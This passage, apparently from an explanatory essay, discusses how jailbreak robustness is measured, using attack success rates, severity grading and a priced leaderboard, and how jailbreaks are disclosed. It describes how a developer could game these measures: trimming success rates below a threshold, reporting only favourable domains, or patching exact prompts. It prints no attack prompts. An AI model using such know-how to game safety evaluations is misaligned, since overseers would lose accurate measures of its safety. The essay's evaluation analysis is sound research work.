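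Severity ratings could address part of the objection. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal resembles CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. A leaderboard could then give a separate price for the most severe jailbreaks.

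### How a price could become a target

The price still depends on an ASR, because an attack counts as universal only if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests. If a developer cut the success rate of the best attacks on its model from 80% to 70%, none of them would count as universal. The price could then jump from tens of dollars to thousands, even though an attacker would still get help with 70% of requests.

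A developer might also raise the price of a jailbreak by making each attempt more expensive, if the calculation includes what the attacker pays to use the model. This would deter some people from searching for a jailbreak, but not someone who already has one. The attacker pays to find it only once, and others can copy it almost for free.

Developers can also train against the techniques that FAR.AI describes. FAR.AI wants them to, because it intends its accompanying Minimal Standard as a floor. The standard tests for weaknesses that other companies have already fixed, so a model that passes may still have others. It also relies on keeping some attacks secret and on planned updates to the test.

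Progress in one domain may not carry over to others. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. A developer that reported only the biological result could make Grok 4.5 look much more robust.

### Keeping the rate or only finding faults

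Maple and colleagues keep ASR in the MLCommons benchmark despite knowing the main criticisms of it. They argue that it is widely used, easy to interpret and suitable for comparison with earlier work. They report it alongside the unsafe-response rate for plain requests and the Resilience Gap. Abandoning ASR would also be difficult, since even FAR.AI's dollar figure depends on an attack success rate.

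The alternative is to use attack testing only to find faults. A single verified success is then enough, and there is no success rate to optimise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave also worked on the AI Security Leaderboard, so he evidently sees a use for both approaches.

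Fault-finding can also give people something to optimise for. If a company pays researchers for each jailbreak they report, they may submit many small variations of the same one. A developer could also block the exact prompts in each report and leave the underlying weakness in place. To find out whether a repair works more generally, the developer has to measure the ASR of new attacks of the same kind.
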